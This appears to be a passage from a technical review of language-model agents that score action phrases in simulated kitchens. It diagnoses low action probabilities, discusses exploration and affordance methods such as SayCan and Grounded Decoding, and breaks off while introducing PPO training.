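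*Selective Commitment for Language-Guided Object Retrieval under Partial Observability* (2026) plans information-gathering actions in advance. The robot can remove a cover or move to a better viewpoint, and a model fitted to earlier recordings predicts what each action would reveal. The planner plans up to three of these actions ahead, then replans from the actual camera images after the robot takes each action. It can use each information-gathering action only once per episode, which prevents the robot from going back and forth between two views.

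An agent that scores a fixed list of actions can search for an unseen object only if the list contains actions for looking. If the agent needs a bowl that could be anywhere in a home, the list needs phrases such as "open the left cupboard" and "look behind the door". The agent scores these against more direct phrases that mention the goal.

An agent can also explore before starting the task. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), the agent does this and then writes notes on how actions change the environment, where information is and which clues are reliable. If an agent scores action phrases, such notes could also put the names of hidden objects into the prompt before the agent needs them.

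## Finding out why a valid action gets little probability

A valid action on the list can be what the task requires and still get so little probability that the agent almost never tries it. A designer who knows the right action in a few states can usually find the cause by printing the token probabilities and rescoring altered phrases. The kitchen and household figures again come from LLaMA-7B before training.

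### Locating the loss

An action's share can be low because its own phrase scores badly or because another candidate scores very well. Comparing their joint probabilities shows which is the case. Late in the tomato and lettuce task, the right action, "take the empty bowl", has a joint probability of only 0.0057%, while the leading phrase has 0.42%, so the bowl phrase needs fixing. In the pancake task, the right action, "put the pancake in the microwave", scores well enough at 1.1%, but "open the microwave" has 12.4%, and it is unclear why that phrase scores so high.

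The negative natural log of each token's probability shows how much that token contributes to a phrase's bad score, because these values add up to the negative log of the joint probability. A token at 50% contributes 0.7, and one at 0.1% contributes 6.9. You can then look for the cause by changing one thing at a time, rescoring the phrase and comparing the joint probabilities.

| Possible cause | Symptom | Test | Remedy |
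|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase length | Many tokens, none of them very improbable, and shorter rivals lead | Divide the logs by the number of words and see whether the action moves up | A length correction, or phrases of similar length |
| Unlikely word | One word collapses and the tokens after it recover | Delete the word or use a common synonym | The ordinary wording, or the sum over several wordings |
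| Unmentioned object | The noun collapses, as "onion" did once the prompt stopped naming it | Name the object in the prompt | A fuller task description, or a list of objects seen earlier |
| Unnatural continuation | The first token collapses | Try other verbs, and read the completed sentence aloud | A different verb, or a different ending for the prompt |
| Wrong belief about the environment | The phrase scores reasonably, but a well-worded wrong action scores far higher | Ask the model about the state and about the effect of each action | A clearer statement in the prompt, an affordance estimate, or training |

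The test for a wrong belief comes last because bad wording can look like a wrong belief. One cause can also hide another. When the agent is holding the whole tomato in the tomato and lettuce task, "put the tomato on the first cutting board" has a raw share of 0.11%. The word "first" has a probability of only 0.43% and accounts for 45% of the phrase's total negative log-probability, though Tan and colleagues attribute the low share to the phrase's length, which is nine tokens. The simpler salad task has only one board, so its phrase omits "first". Without that word, and with the simpler phrase's probabilities for "cutting board", the share would be about 20%.

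The prompt at that point mentions "two fixed cutting boards" but doesn't call either one the first, so the word "first" is unlikely. Deleting "first" would leave two commands with the same phrase, so the designer would have to name the boards in the prompt or offer a single command for any free board.

### The empty bowl

Once both vegetables are chopped, the agent should fetch the bowl. The costs of the phrase are:

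| Token | "take" | "the" | "empty" | "bow" | "l" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 18.07% | 45.56% | 0.09% | 77.65% | 99.69% |
| Cost | 1.7 | 0.8 | 7.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

"Take" is the most probable first token of any phrase on the list, almost three times as probable as "pick". Token probability drops sharply at "empty", which accounts for 72% of the action's total negative log-probability, and recovers right afterwards. The action gets a share of 0.54%, so an agent that samples would choose it about once in 185 visits to this state. Word normalisation raises the share to 7.01%, or about once in 14 visits.

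Tan and colleagues added "empty" to make the agent less likely to take the bowl at the start. An agent that does so can do little except deliver it and incur a penalty. The change worked, since the phrase has a share of only 0.70% at the start. Using the probability of "bow" from the simpler salad, where the phrase is "take the bowl", suggests that the share would have been about 63% without "empty".

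But the word is just as improbable when the agent needs the bowl. Its probability is between 0.05% and 0.30% in all eight prompts that offer the phrase, and it is highest when the agent is already holding the bowl. By the same kind of estimate, the plain phrase would get about 73% when fetching the bowl is the right action. Even if "bow" were ten times less probable than in the simpler salad, the plain phrase would still get 21%.

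Deleting "empty" everywhere would therefore make the agent fetch the bowl too early instead of failing to fetch it. A script could drop the word once both vegetables are chopped, which would give good scores before and after that point. But dropping the word would then signal to the agent when to fetch the bowl, so the designer should report it as a hint.

### The open microwave

When the agent holds the pancake at the open microwave, "open the microwave" gets 79.13%, and the right action, putting the pancake in, gets 7.33%. Most of the gap arises at the first token, where "open" is more probable than "put". No token in the middle of the right phrase has a sharply lower probability. Length explains little of the gap. Word normalisation narrows it to 33.88% against 32.27%, but "open the microwave" still ranks higher.

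A wrong belief is a plausible explanation, and Tan and colleagues explain the error similarly when it recurs one step later. The pancake is now inside and the agent should close the door, but "open the microwave" gets 60.07% of the probability and closing it gets 39.91%. They conclude that the model still has to learn to use "open" and "close" correctly. However, the door's state does affect the model's probabilities. Opening the door is about 430 times as probable as putting the pancake in when the door is closed, but only 11 times as probable when it is open.

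The model might wrongly believe that the microwave door is closed, or it might not take into account that opening an open door achieves nothing. A designer can test these possibilities with separate questions, such as "Is the microwave open or closed?" and "What would change if you opened it now?" *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of question. In its experiment, gpt-oss-20b moved through a grid with a key and a locked door, writing out its reasoning before each move. The researchers asked it which neighbouring cells were walls and what each move would do.

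In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and still moved that way. They also tracked which action the model favoured as its reasoning progressed. It switched from a best action to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases its answers to all six questions about the current state remained correct. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in a game of choosing between buttons with unknown payoffs. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model correctly worked out the best button to try in 87% of its written calculations, but when the calculation was right, it pressed that button only 21% of the time.

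If LLaMA-7B answered both questions about the microwave correctly, stating the facts more clearly would probably not help much. Tan and colleagues report no such test, so the wrong belief remains a hypothesis, and contextual entrainment is a competing one. Replacing "opened" with "ajar" in the prompt and rescoring the candidates would show how much the repeated verb matters.

Removing "open the microwave" from the list whenever the door is open would not be enough. The remaining shares would rescale to about 64% for closing the microwave and 35% for putting the pancake in. A validity filter would not remove closing the microwave, because it is a valid action.

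### How low probabilities compound

A task with several steps multiplies these problems. For the six steps of the tomato salad, the raw shares of the actions that the trained agent takes give

0.5524 × 0.5769 × 0.3791 × 0.3827 × 0.5544 × 0.2054 ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5%. No single share is below 20%, yet the untrained agent would follow the sequence without a mistake only once in about 190 episodes. The table gives the same product for three of the published sequences. It also gives the average number of decisions needed if every mistake left the situation unchanged, which is the sum of 1/p over the steps, where p is the share of the right action.

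| | Pancake | Tomato salad | Tomato and lettuce salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Chance of no mistakes, raw | 1.5% | 0.5% | 6 in 10¹⁴ |
| Chance of no mistakes, word-normalised | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.4 in 10⁸ |
| Average decisions with harmless mistakes, raw | 21 | 15 | about 2,030 |
| Average decisions with harmless mistakes, word-normalised | 16 | 21 | 66 |
| Episodes that the untrained agent completed | 81% | 36% | 0% |

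Real success rates can be far higher than the products because the agent can try again. An agent that tries to open a microwave that is already open loses only one of its 50 steps. It needs about 14 attempts on average to put the pancake in, which usually fits within an episode. The products also count only one order of steps, although chopping the lettuce before the tomato would work just as well.

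The two measures can rank scoring methods differently. In the pancake task, word normalisation makes a perfect run less likely but reduces the average number of decisions, because it removes the one very low share. Five very low shares dominate the tomato and lettuce salad task. The shares for the other five steps multiply to about 4%.

In the kitchen, mistakes undo progress and use up time, which probably explains why the untrained agent completed only 36% of tomato salads. If mistakes were harmless, a tomato salad would have taken just 15 to 21 decisions. These setbacks also make 66 decisions barely enough for the harder salad.

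### The harm to learning

Training on reward can raise the probability of a good action only after the agent has tried it. Tan and colleagues collected 128 decisions between updates in the kitchen tasks and discarded each batch after using it once. If the agent had needed the bowl at all 128 decisions, the raw policy would have taken it 0.7 times on average, and the word-normalised policy nine times. In practice, most decisions in a batch come from other states.

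Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured how much the starting probability matters. They rewarded models only for producing one film quotation. A model that began at 3.5% reached 99.9% after a plateau, one that began at 0.5% reached 10%, and one that began at 0% stayed there. The models differed in size, but the second model reached 98.7% when extra training on the quotation first raised its starting probability to 14%. The threshold isn't universal, since a model that began at 3.9% on a competition mathematics problem reached only 10% with the same kind of all-or-nothing reward.

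Partial credit raised the model that began at 0.5% to nearly 50% on the quotation, and the mathematics model to 92%. In the kitchen, the model gets partial credit for chopping, but none for taking the bowl or filling it.

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, describe the mechanism for policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO. In the simplest case, each action has its own adjustable score θ(a), which changes at the rate

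dθ(a)/dt = π(a) · U(a)

where U(a) is the action's reward minus the average reward under the current policy. An action with a share of 0.5% therefore learns a hundred times more slowly than an equally good one with 50%. In their example, three actions pay 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and begin with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The score of the second-best action at first rises more than four times as fast as that of the best, simply because the agent takes it more often. The policy settles near the second-best action and needs over 7,000 updates to escape, even with exact gradients. A language model shares its weights between phrases, so these rates are only a guide to how it would learn.

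Penalizing the wrong action does not necessarily help the right one either. RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, show that when an update lowers the probability of a sampled token, most of the lost probability goes to the other probable tokens. The same calculation applies to actions. When the agent is holding the whole tomato in the harder salad, "serve the dish" has the highest probability, 49%. If each action had its own score, about 72% of the probability removed by a penalty would go to "pick up the lettuce" and 25% to "pick up the tomato". The two phrases for putting the tomato on a board would together get about 0.1%.

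#### Avoiding the state that leads to success

Penalties for a mistake can also discourage the correct action that came before it, as in the earlier example of serving the whole tomato. Suppose the agent does take the bowl once both vegetables are chopped. In the next state, "serve the dish" has a raw share of 89.67%, and the two phrases for putting a vegetable in the bowl have 5.58% together. The agent would deliver the empty bowl about 16 times for each time it began to fill the bowl. Those deliveries would add up to 1.6 in penalties, more than the reward of 1 for completing the salad. Taking the bowl therefore looks like a bad choice from the agent's experience so far, and training lowers its probability further.

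Psychologists and economists call this pattern the hot stove effect. A learner that avoids an option after bad results stops collecting the evidence that would correct its estimate. Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even when the learner only chooses the option less often. This matters here because a softmax policy never rules an action out.

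The agent can escape if it learns that serving is the mistake, and so serves less often, before it starts taking the bowl less often. It has plenty of data to learn this from, since it serves nine times out of ten once it holds the bowl.

Tan and colleagues see the same danger for an unnormalised agent at the microwave. The unnormalised agent's reward dropped suddenly during training in three of their four tasks, which is consistent with avoidance. The exception was the tomato and lettuce salad, where the agent learned to finish every test episode even though the penalised action dominates most strongly there. VirtualHome has no penalties, so an agent at the microwave loses only time. A designer could detect avoidance directly by plotting the probability of the action that leads into the difficult state, such as taking the bowl, and checking whether it falls before the reward does.

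### Comparing the remedies

Any method that raises the probability of a neglected action lowers the probability of others. The table compares several methods at the bowl step and at the step before it, when the agent should chop the lettuce. The temperature and random-action rows are calculated from the published probabilities, and the plain-phrase row is an estimate.

| Change | Taking the bowl, when right | Chopping the lettuce, when right |
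|---|---|---|
| None (raw scores) | 0.5% | 72% |
| A random action 10% of the time | 1.7% | 66% |
| Temperature 2 | 3.5% | 48% |
| Temperature 4 | 7.7% | 30% |
| Word normalisation | 7.0% | 20% |
| "take the bowl" at every step | about 73% | about 36% |

Rewording gives by far the largest gain for the bowl because it removes the cause. It can also help when no listed phrase looks wrong. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) studies robot models that turn images and instructions into movements. Randomly varying the movements tends to repeat the same failures, whereas a new instruction changes behaviour throughout the attempt. Adding "completely" to one placement instruction turned a failure into a success without any training. However, a person or another model has to find the right words.

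Raising the temperature requires no diagnosis, but it weakens good preferences along with bad ones. Sometimes choosing an action at random does less damage to good preferences and guarantees every action a minimum probability, here 1.25%. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) recommends such a minimum during training to stop an agent from committing permanently to an inferior action. If the designer trains one policy while sampling from another, the updates must correct for the difference.

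An exploration bonus rewards the agent for trying something new. In the button game, Schmied and colleagues added a reward of 1 for each untried button the agent pressed during training, which raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. Making the agent press every button once at the start improved results most. Neither method would suit the kitchen task unchanged, because a bonus of 1 would equal the reward for the whole task and trying every action would include making wrong deliveries. The agent also receives a bonus only after taking the action, so the bonus cannot speed up the first attempt at an action with a probability of 0.5%.

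Training on demonstrations doesn't require the agent to find the action by chance. After training on 32,000 runs of an expert strategy, Schmied and colleagues' model performed about as well as the expert. But someone must supply the right behaviour, which is easy for making a salad in ten steps and much harder for an open-ended task.

When the agent never succeeds, easier tasks may have the same effect. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found that partial credit and incentives for diversity failed on a graph-search problem that their model never solved, but adding easier problems to the training set worked without changing the algorithm. In the kitchen, some episodes could begin with both chopped vegetables already in the bowl. The agent would then need only one right action, which has a word-normalised share of 11%, and the designer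 could gradually start episodes earlier in the task.

When the cause is a wrong belief, the agent's own experience can help correct it. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) describes collecting a model's interactions and training the model to predict the current and next state before training it on reward. In the microwave example, this data would include many attempts to open a door that is already open, each followed by the same description of the kitchen.

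## Adding a separate estimate of whether an action can succeed

A designer can also leave the language model unchanged and combine its scores with a separate estimate of each action's chance of success, called an affordance. SayCan, the kitchen robot mentioned earlier, is the best-known system that does this. Tan and colleagues describe their untrained agent as similar to SayCan with every affordance set to 1.

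### How SayCan chooses a skill

The robot has a list of skills, such as "find an apple" and "pick up the apple". Each skill comes with a text description, a controller that moves the robot, and an affordance estimate. Once a user has given an instruction, the system of Ahn and colleagues repeats these steps:

1. PaLM, a 2022 language model with 540 billion parameters, scores the description of each skill as the next step of the robot's answer.
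2. An affordance function estimates the probability that the skill would succeed now. For picking things up, this is a neural network that takes the camera image and the skill's description.
3. The program multiplies the score by the affordance estimate.
4. The robot carries out the skill with the largest product.
5. The program appends the name of that skill to the prompt and starts again, until "done" has the largest product.

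The network in step 2 is a value function, which in reinforcement learning predicts how much reward will follow. Ahn and colleagues gave a reward of 1 when the robot completed the skill and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward equals the probability of success. In practice, the outputs needed rescaling before they could serve as probabilities. For picking things up, a raw value v of 0.2 or less counts as impossible and one of 0.5 or more as certain:

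affordance = (v − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2), limited to the range from 0 to 1

Other estimates follow simple rules. Putting an object down always gets 1, and "done" gets 0.1, so that the plan ends when no other skill is feasible. The robot picks things up with a controller trained on demonstrations, but the estimate of whether a pick will succeed comes from the value function of a different controller, trained by reinforcement learning, that the robot doesn't use.

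Here is a constructed example. A user asks for an apple, and there is none in view.

| Skill | Language model's score | Affordance estimate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pick up the apple" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| "find an apple" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

With the language model alone, the robot would try to pick up an apple that isn't there. With the affordance estimates, it looks for an apple first. Once an apple is in front of the camera, the affordance estimate for picking it up rises, and the robot selects that skill.

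### What the product assumes

The quantity that matters is the probability that a skill makes progress on the instruction. Ahn and colleagues assume that a skill that fails makes no progress, and that a skill that succeeds makes progress with the probability that the language model gives its description:

P(progress | i, s, ℓ) ∝ P(success | s, ℓ) · P(ℓ | i)

Here i is the instruction, s is the state and ℓ is the description of the skill. The last factor is the weak point because a skill whose description has a probability of 2% is not necessarily useful 2% of the time. The ranking would still be correct if usefulness were proportional to likelihood, with the same constant for every skill, but long descriptions and unusual wordings break that proportionality, as earlier sections showed.

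The language model's probabilities and the affordance estimates also vary over very different ranges. In the first kitchen decision with LLaMA-7B, "pick up the tomato" is more than 600 times as probable as "walk to the cutting board". Affordance estimates of 0.1 and 1 change that ratio by a factor of only 10, so they could not reverse the order. After word normalisation the ratio is 3 to 1, and the same estimates, with the lower one given to the tomato action, would reverse it. The choice of length correction therefore affects how much the affordance estimate counts, and a designer who adds an affordance estimate to an existing agent should check the balance between the two factors on states where the right action is known.

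In the formula, the language model's factor does not depend on the state. If the prompt describes the scene, however, the likelihood already reflects some of what is feasible, and the product counts it twice. The formula also does not account for what the agent learns from an action. Opening an empty cupboard brings the robot no closer to holding an apple, but it rules out one place the apple could be.

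An affordance estimate can't correct a preference for an action that is possible but wrong. For example, LLaMA-7B gives 89.67% to serving an empty bowl. This action would succeed, so a perfect affordance estimate would be 1, and the action would still score highest.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, handle the language model's factor differently. To remove the effect of length, the model writes four possible next steps, then scores letters for them and for "an option not listed here". These scores are still uncalibrated, so the program uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from 400 scenarios in which the right option is known. The right option passes this threshold in, say, 85% of those scenarios, with a small allowance for chance. In a new scenario, the robot acts if exactly one option passes and otherwise asks a person. In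 their tests, the robot needed 10% to 24% less help than with other methods. The guarantee limits how often the right option is excluded, but only in new scenarios of the same kind as the 400. A score of 0.6 still does not mean a 60% chance that the step is useful.

### When the value function is wrong about a hidden object

In the apple example, picking up scores higher than finding once its affordance estimate exceeds 0.27 / 0.6 = 0.45. On SayCan's scale for picking things up, estimates of 0.1 and 0.45 correspond to raw values of 0.23 and 0.335. An error of about 0.1 in the network's raw output, perhaps because a red ball looks like an apple, is therefore enough to make the robot reach for an apple that isn't there.

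The program appends "pick up the apple" to the prompt even if the attempt failed, so the natural next step is to bring the apple to the user. Putting the apple down has an affordance of 1 whether or not the robot is holding it. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't easily react when a skill fails despite a high value. The opposite error, a low value for an apple in plain view, may only cause a detour, because the language model will score picking up the apple even higher once the prompt lists "find an apple" as done.

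Even a well-trained value function has a limit under partial observability. If it receives only the current image o, the best it can do is average over the states that could have produced that image:

P(success | o, ℓ) = Σₛ P(success | s, ℓ) b(s)

where b(s) is the belief based on the image alone. Suppose the robot sees an apple in a drawer and closes the drawer. "Pick up the apple" now rightly gets a low value, but it would get the same low value if there were no apple in the building. The estimate rules out a futile grasp and gives no help with where to look.

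SayCan did not have to solve that problem. Its "find" skills drove the robot to object locations that the program already had, and their affordance depended on distance over a range of 100 metres. An object five metres away gets 0.95 by the formula that Ahn and colleagues appear to intend (the printed one always gives 1). If a robot had to search, the 0.9 in the example would have to come from a belief about where apples are, and the time and effort of checking each place would matter too.

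### The tests on 101 instructions

In 2022, Ahn and colleagues tested the system on 101 instructions, from "let go of the coke can" to requests that take ten or more steps. A plan counted as a success if two of three human raters judged that the chosen skills could fulfil the instruction. An execution counted as a success if two of three raters agreed, after watching the robot, that it had fulfilled the instruction.

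| Version | Planning success | Execution success |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, mock kitchen used for training the skills | 84% | 74% |
| Full system, real office kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| Scoring without value functions | 67% | not reported |
| Free writing, mapped to the nearest skill | 74% | not reported |

These are early results with a language model that is now four years old, so the comparison between versions is more informative than the totals. The full system produced 17 more correct plans than the version without value functions. Eleven of the instructions tested whether the robot took its own situation into account, for example by asking it to put a can on the counter when it already held the can. On these, adding the value functions raised the number of correct plans from two to seven. On the other 90 instructions, the number rose from 66 to 78.

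Scoring without value functions did slightly worse than free writing, though the difference of seven plans out of 101 could be chance. SayCan's advantage in this test therefore came from the affordance estimates, not from scoring itself. Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of the remaining errors to the language model, which often ended long tasks too early, and 35% to the affordance estimates.

Value functions did not predict feasibility very accurately. *PaLM-E* (2023) describes a model that takes images and text and answers questions such as whether a given skill is possible in the scene. On data from a similar kitchen robot, the best version had an F1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.63 for value functions with a cut-off and 0.62 for an image model with no robot training. (F1 combines the share of skills judged feasible that really are and the share of feasible skills that the method finds,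 and 1 is perfect.)

In more recent robots, the planning model often receives the image itself. In *Learning Affordances at Inference-Time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), the planner receives an image, a list of movable objects and examples of how to phrase commands, but no information about when each command is feasible. It is still unclear whether such models can work this out. *GroundAct* (2025) tested 15 models on inferring feasibility from a text description of the environment. More information did not consistently improve the results, and fine-tuning helped models carry out actions more than it helped them recognise what an agent can't do.

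### Feasible steps that lead nowhere

Affordance errors do not seem to be the main problem, because perfect estimates still leave most plans wrong. *CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt SayCan in VirtualHome, where a program can check exactly whether an action is possible. Every plan was executable, but human judges called only 28.9% of the plans correct. The earlier method of Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, which maps free-form text to allowed actions, produced executable plans 72.5% of the time and correct ones 38.2% of the time.

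Raman and colleagues explain that the filter "funnels" the plan into a dead end. For example, an agent with full hands can't pick up the next object until it puts something down. The filter removes picking up, but putting down still has a low likelihood, so the agent takes the most likely feasible action instead and its hands stay full. Their method tells the model why the step failed and asks for a correction. With this method, 49.6% of plans were correct and 96.3% were executable.

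The comparison is not entirely fair to SayCan. VirtualHome has over 50,000 possible actions, so the program scored at most 1,500 per step, chosen by their similarity to a step the model had written. The judges also agreed only moderately with each other. In a further run, a random 6% of the affordance judgements were wrong, and correct plans fell to 22.6%. With 1,500 candidates, that is about 90 wrong judgements per step, so a small error rate does more damage when the list is long.

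*PaLM-E* includes a similar test with simulated blocks. SayCan with perfect affordances solved only 38.7% of one kind of planning task and 33.3% of another, because knowing which actions are possible now is not enough to tell which ones will make the goal possible later.

*SayCanPay* (Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt, 2023) adds a third factor, payoff, and multiplies it by likelihood and feasibility. A small network estimates each action's payoff, which is higher the closer the action brings the plan to its end. In a grid world like BabyAI-Text, the language model Vicuna completed 62 of 100 tasks with likelihood alone, 81 with feasibility added and 88 with all three. But the feasibility and payoff networks both learned from expert plans, and they could reduce success in new settings. With another model, Flan-T5, and unfamiliar arrangements of blocks and bowls, success fell from 94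 with likelihood alone to 26 with feasibility added and 18 with all three.

Part of the reason may be how the feasibility network was trained. Its positive examples were the actions the expert took, and its negative examples were actions from other moments and other tasks. Some of the negative examples were probably possible actions that the expert didn't take next, so the network learned to predict partly whether an action was possible and partly whether the expert would take it.

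### Combining the two estimates token by token

SayCan takes a lot of computation when the list of skills is long. *LLM-Planner* (2022) adapted SayCan to ALFRED, a set of simulated household tasks, and gave it perfect knowledge of the scene to shorten the list. SayCan still needed 22 calls to the language model per task, compared with about 7 for a planner that writes its own steps.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded Decoding*, avoid the list. The language model writes the command, and at each position a grounding function G adjusts the choice of token. In the simplest version, the program picks the token w with the largest value of

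P(w | earlier tokens, instruction) · G(earlier tokens and w | s)

It repeats this until the command is complete, then passes it to a controller that accepts free-form commands. The grounding function has to score unfinished commands. For example, "Pick up the" should score high if the robot can pick up anything, and the score should drop only when the next word names something out of reach.

A system can multiply several grounding functions together. In simulated table-top tasks, one function came from the robot's controller, another gave commands involving knives or red boxes a score of almost zero, and a third favoured objects that a user preferred.

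Choosing one token at a time has the same weakness as masking tokens, described earlier. In the apple example, suppose there is also a sponge on the table. The model gives "pick" 0.6 and "find" 0.3, and the grounding function gives both 0.9, since the robot can pick up the sponge. "Pick" therefore scores 0.54 and "find" 0.27, so the program writes "pick up the". If the model then gives "apple" 0.8 and "sponge" 0.1, and the grounding function gives them 0.1 and 0.9, "sponge" scores 0.09 and "apple" 0.08. The robot fetches a sponge for someone who wanted an apple. Beam search, which keeps several partial commands instead of one, would let the program still choose "find an apple".

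The results fit this explanation. In a direct comparison, SayCan succeeded in 64% of episodes, Grounded Decoding with beam search in 60%, and Grounded Decoding choosing one token at a time in 50%. SayCan processed 114 times as many tokens as the one-token-at-a-time version and about 26 times as many as the beam search version. In the hardest simulated maze, grounding raised success from 54% to 78%, and adding beam search raised it further, to 88%.

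The method's derivation is also looser than SayCan's. Assuming that the instruction and the state are independent, both in general and for a given command, Bayes' rule gives

P(command | s, i) ∝ P(command | i) · P(command | s) / P(command)

Huang and colleagues drop the denominator by assuming that all commands are equally probable beforehand. The correction for competing phrasings divides by the same kind of quantity, so dropping the denominator lets common wordings keep their advantage. Their formula also multiplies by the grounding score at every token, which adds a second penalty for length. A command that scores 0.9 throughout keeps 90% of its probability if it has one token and 59% if it has five.

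In a test on a real kitchen robot, an object detector guided the model while it wrote a short explanation, and SayCan's scoring then chose the actions. The share of correct plans rose from 33% to 58% on requests that didn't name the object. Every object needed was in view, so the test provides little evidence about hidden ones.

### Training a scorer on near misses

The Contrastive World Model, which Banerjee (2026), in *CWM*, proposes, learns feasibility from text. It is a version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, that scores an action by its log-likelihood after a description of the state. The training data come from ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. Each example pairs one executable action a⁺ with 16 negatives a₁⁻, …, a₁₆⁻, and the main part of the loss is

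L = −log [ exp(f(s, a⁺)/τ) / (exp(f(s, a⁺)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(f(s, aᵢ⁻)/τ)) ]

where f is the score and τ = 0.6. The fraction is the executable action's share of a softmax over all 17 candidates. If it leads every negative by 2 points, its share is 64% and the loss is 0.45. If one near miss draws level, the share drops to 39% and the loss rises to 0.93, so the training concentrates on close rivals. A smaller term penalises the model when the executable action is less than 2 points above the average negative.

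There are three kinds of negatives: actions that do nothing (such as pushing an immovable object), actions that the simulator rejects, and actions from other tasks that don't suit the current one, which serve as the hard negatives in training. For testing, Banerjee adds near misses that change one word, such as "cool the water" instead of "heat the water". The comparison model uses the same architecture and data but is trained to classify each action separately as valid or invalid.

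| Test set | Cases | Contrastive | Judged separately | Untrained Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused by the simulator | 225 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 68.9% |
| From another task | 306 | 95.4% | 92.2% | 86.0% |
| One word changed | 74 | 93.2% | 86.5% | 48.6% |

The figures show how often the valid action ranked first. Both kinds of training help a great deal, and the contrastive loss improves results further on the harder sets. On the one-word changes, the contrastive model got 69 cases right, compared with 64 for the other trained model. Even if the contrastive model was right in every case where the two differed, a difference of five would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The set is also fairly easy, since random scores rank the valid action first in 59% of cases.

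Some of the hard negatives raise the same doubt as in SayCanPay. For example, heating water is physically possible even when the task calls for cooling it. A model that learns to reject heating in that case has learned something about the task that may be useful, but it hasn't learned whether the action is feasible.

In a second experiment, Banerjee had the model rank the actions that ScienceWorld listed as valid at each step of an expert's solution, but did not test it inside a full agent. The expert's action was among the top ten 60% of the time on familiar kinds of task and 50% of the time on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar tasks, the comparison model ranked the expert's action in the top ten 49% of the time, but put it first more often (19% against 15%). A filter that kept ten actions would therefore discard the expert's choice about half the time on new kinds of task, although another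 action might sometimes work as well. Because every candidate was already valid, the experiment measured how often the model agreed with the expert, not how well it could remove impossible actions.

### Hard masks and what each method presupposes

Some environments provide an exact list of valid actions. The program then applies a hard mask, which sets the probability of every other action to zero and rescales the rest. The mask never excludes a valid action or allows an invalid one, but the agent depends on it.

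Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, measured this dependence with conventional neural networks in Craftax, a game with 43 actions. One of them, descending a staircase, is essential but rarely possible. Without a mask, the agent tries it in the wrong places and learns to avoid it. Because the network shares its weights between situations, the probability also falls at staircases that the agent has never reached, from 2.3% to below 0.01% early in training. A mask prevents this, but the network then never learns when descending is possible:

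| Training of the strongest network | Score with the true mask | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | not applicable | 43.9 |
| True mask | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| True mask, plus learning to predict it | 48.8 | 43.2, using the predicted mask |

The learned predictor replaces most of the missing information, but the final score is no better than that of an agent trained without a mask. The predictor worked only when training gave more weight to mistakes that would change the agent's behaviour. With all actions weighted equally, the score under the predicted mask was 21.2. The predictor needed correct labels throughout training, so it suits a robot that trains in a simulator and then works in a real kitchen.

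The methods in this section differ mainly in what they need to know:

| Method | Needed in advance | Used at each step | Treatment of an action judged impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | A list of skills, with training data or a rule for each kind | Camera image, distance or a fixed value | Lower score |
| Grounded Decoding | A controller for free-form commands, and a function that scores unfinished ones | Image or written rules | Lower score for the tokens that lead to it |
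| Contrastive World Model | Logs of actions that worked and failed | Text description of the state | Lower rank |
| Learned mask | Correct validity labels during training | The agent's observation | Removed |
| Hard mask | Exact rules for validity | The true state | Removed |

If a mistaken estimate only lowers an action's score, the action can still be chosen when its likelihood is high enough, but a mask that wrongly removes the only useful action makes the task impossible.

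Under partial observability, a hard mask can also reveal information the agent hasn't observed. Suppose a bowl is in one of two cupboards, and "take the bowl from the left cupboard" is on the list only when the bowl is there. The agent can then work out where the bowl is from the list, without opening either cupboard, so the task no longer tests its ability to search. The designer can avoid this by computing the mask from what the agent has observed so far and always allowing the agent to open a closed cupboard.

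A learned mask has the opposite fault of removing actions the agent needs. If the bowl is equally likely to be in any of three cupboards, the "take" action for each cupboard has a one-in-three chance of being valid. Zabounidis and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.5, so an accurate predictor removes all three actions. An agent with no separate action for looking can then never find the bowl.

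## Training the agent on reward and testing it on new wordings

Training on reward changes the language model's weights, which prompts, length corrections and affordance estimates leave unchanged. Actions that earned reward in the environment then score higher when a similar prompt comes up again. Two groups developed this for scored actions at about the same time, Carta and colleagues with GLAM and Tan and colleagues with TWOSOME. Both methods use PPO, and both produced agents that succeeded far more often than the untrained models. Tests on GLAM's agent and on later agents show that much of this success can disappear when the commands or the prompt format change.

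### From a reward to the tokens of a phrase

PPO takes the agent's policy, after any length correction, as the probability of each action. Once the agent has acted for a while, the program estimates how much better each action turned out than expected:

A(x, a) = Q(x, a) − V(x)

Q is the future reward after taking action a at prompt x, and V is the average future reward from x under the current policy. A small added network, the critic, estimates V from the prompt. Q can be estimated by adding the reward received to the critic's estimate for the next prompt. If the critic predicts 0.5 at the start of the tomato salad task and 0.7 once the agent has the tomato, picking it up has an advantage A = Q − V of about 0.2.

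PPO then adjusts the weights to increase the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A), where ρ = π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x)

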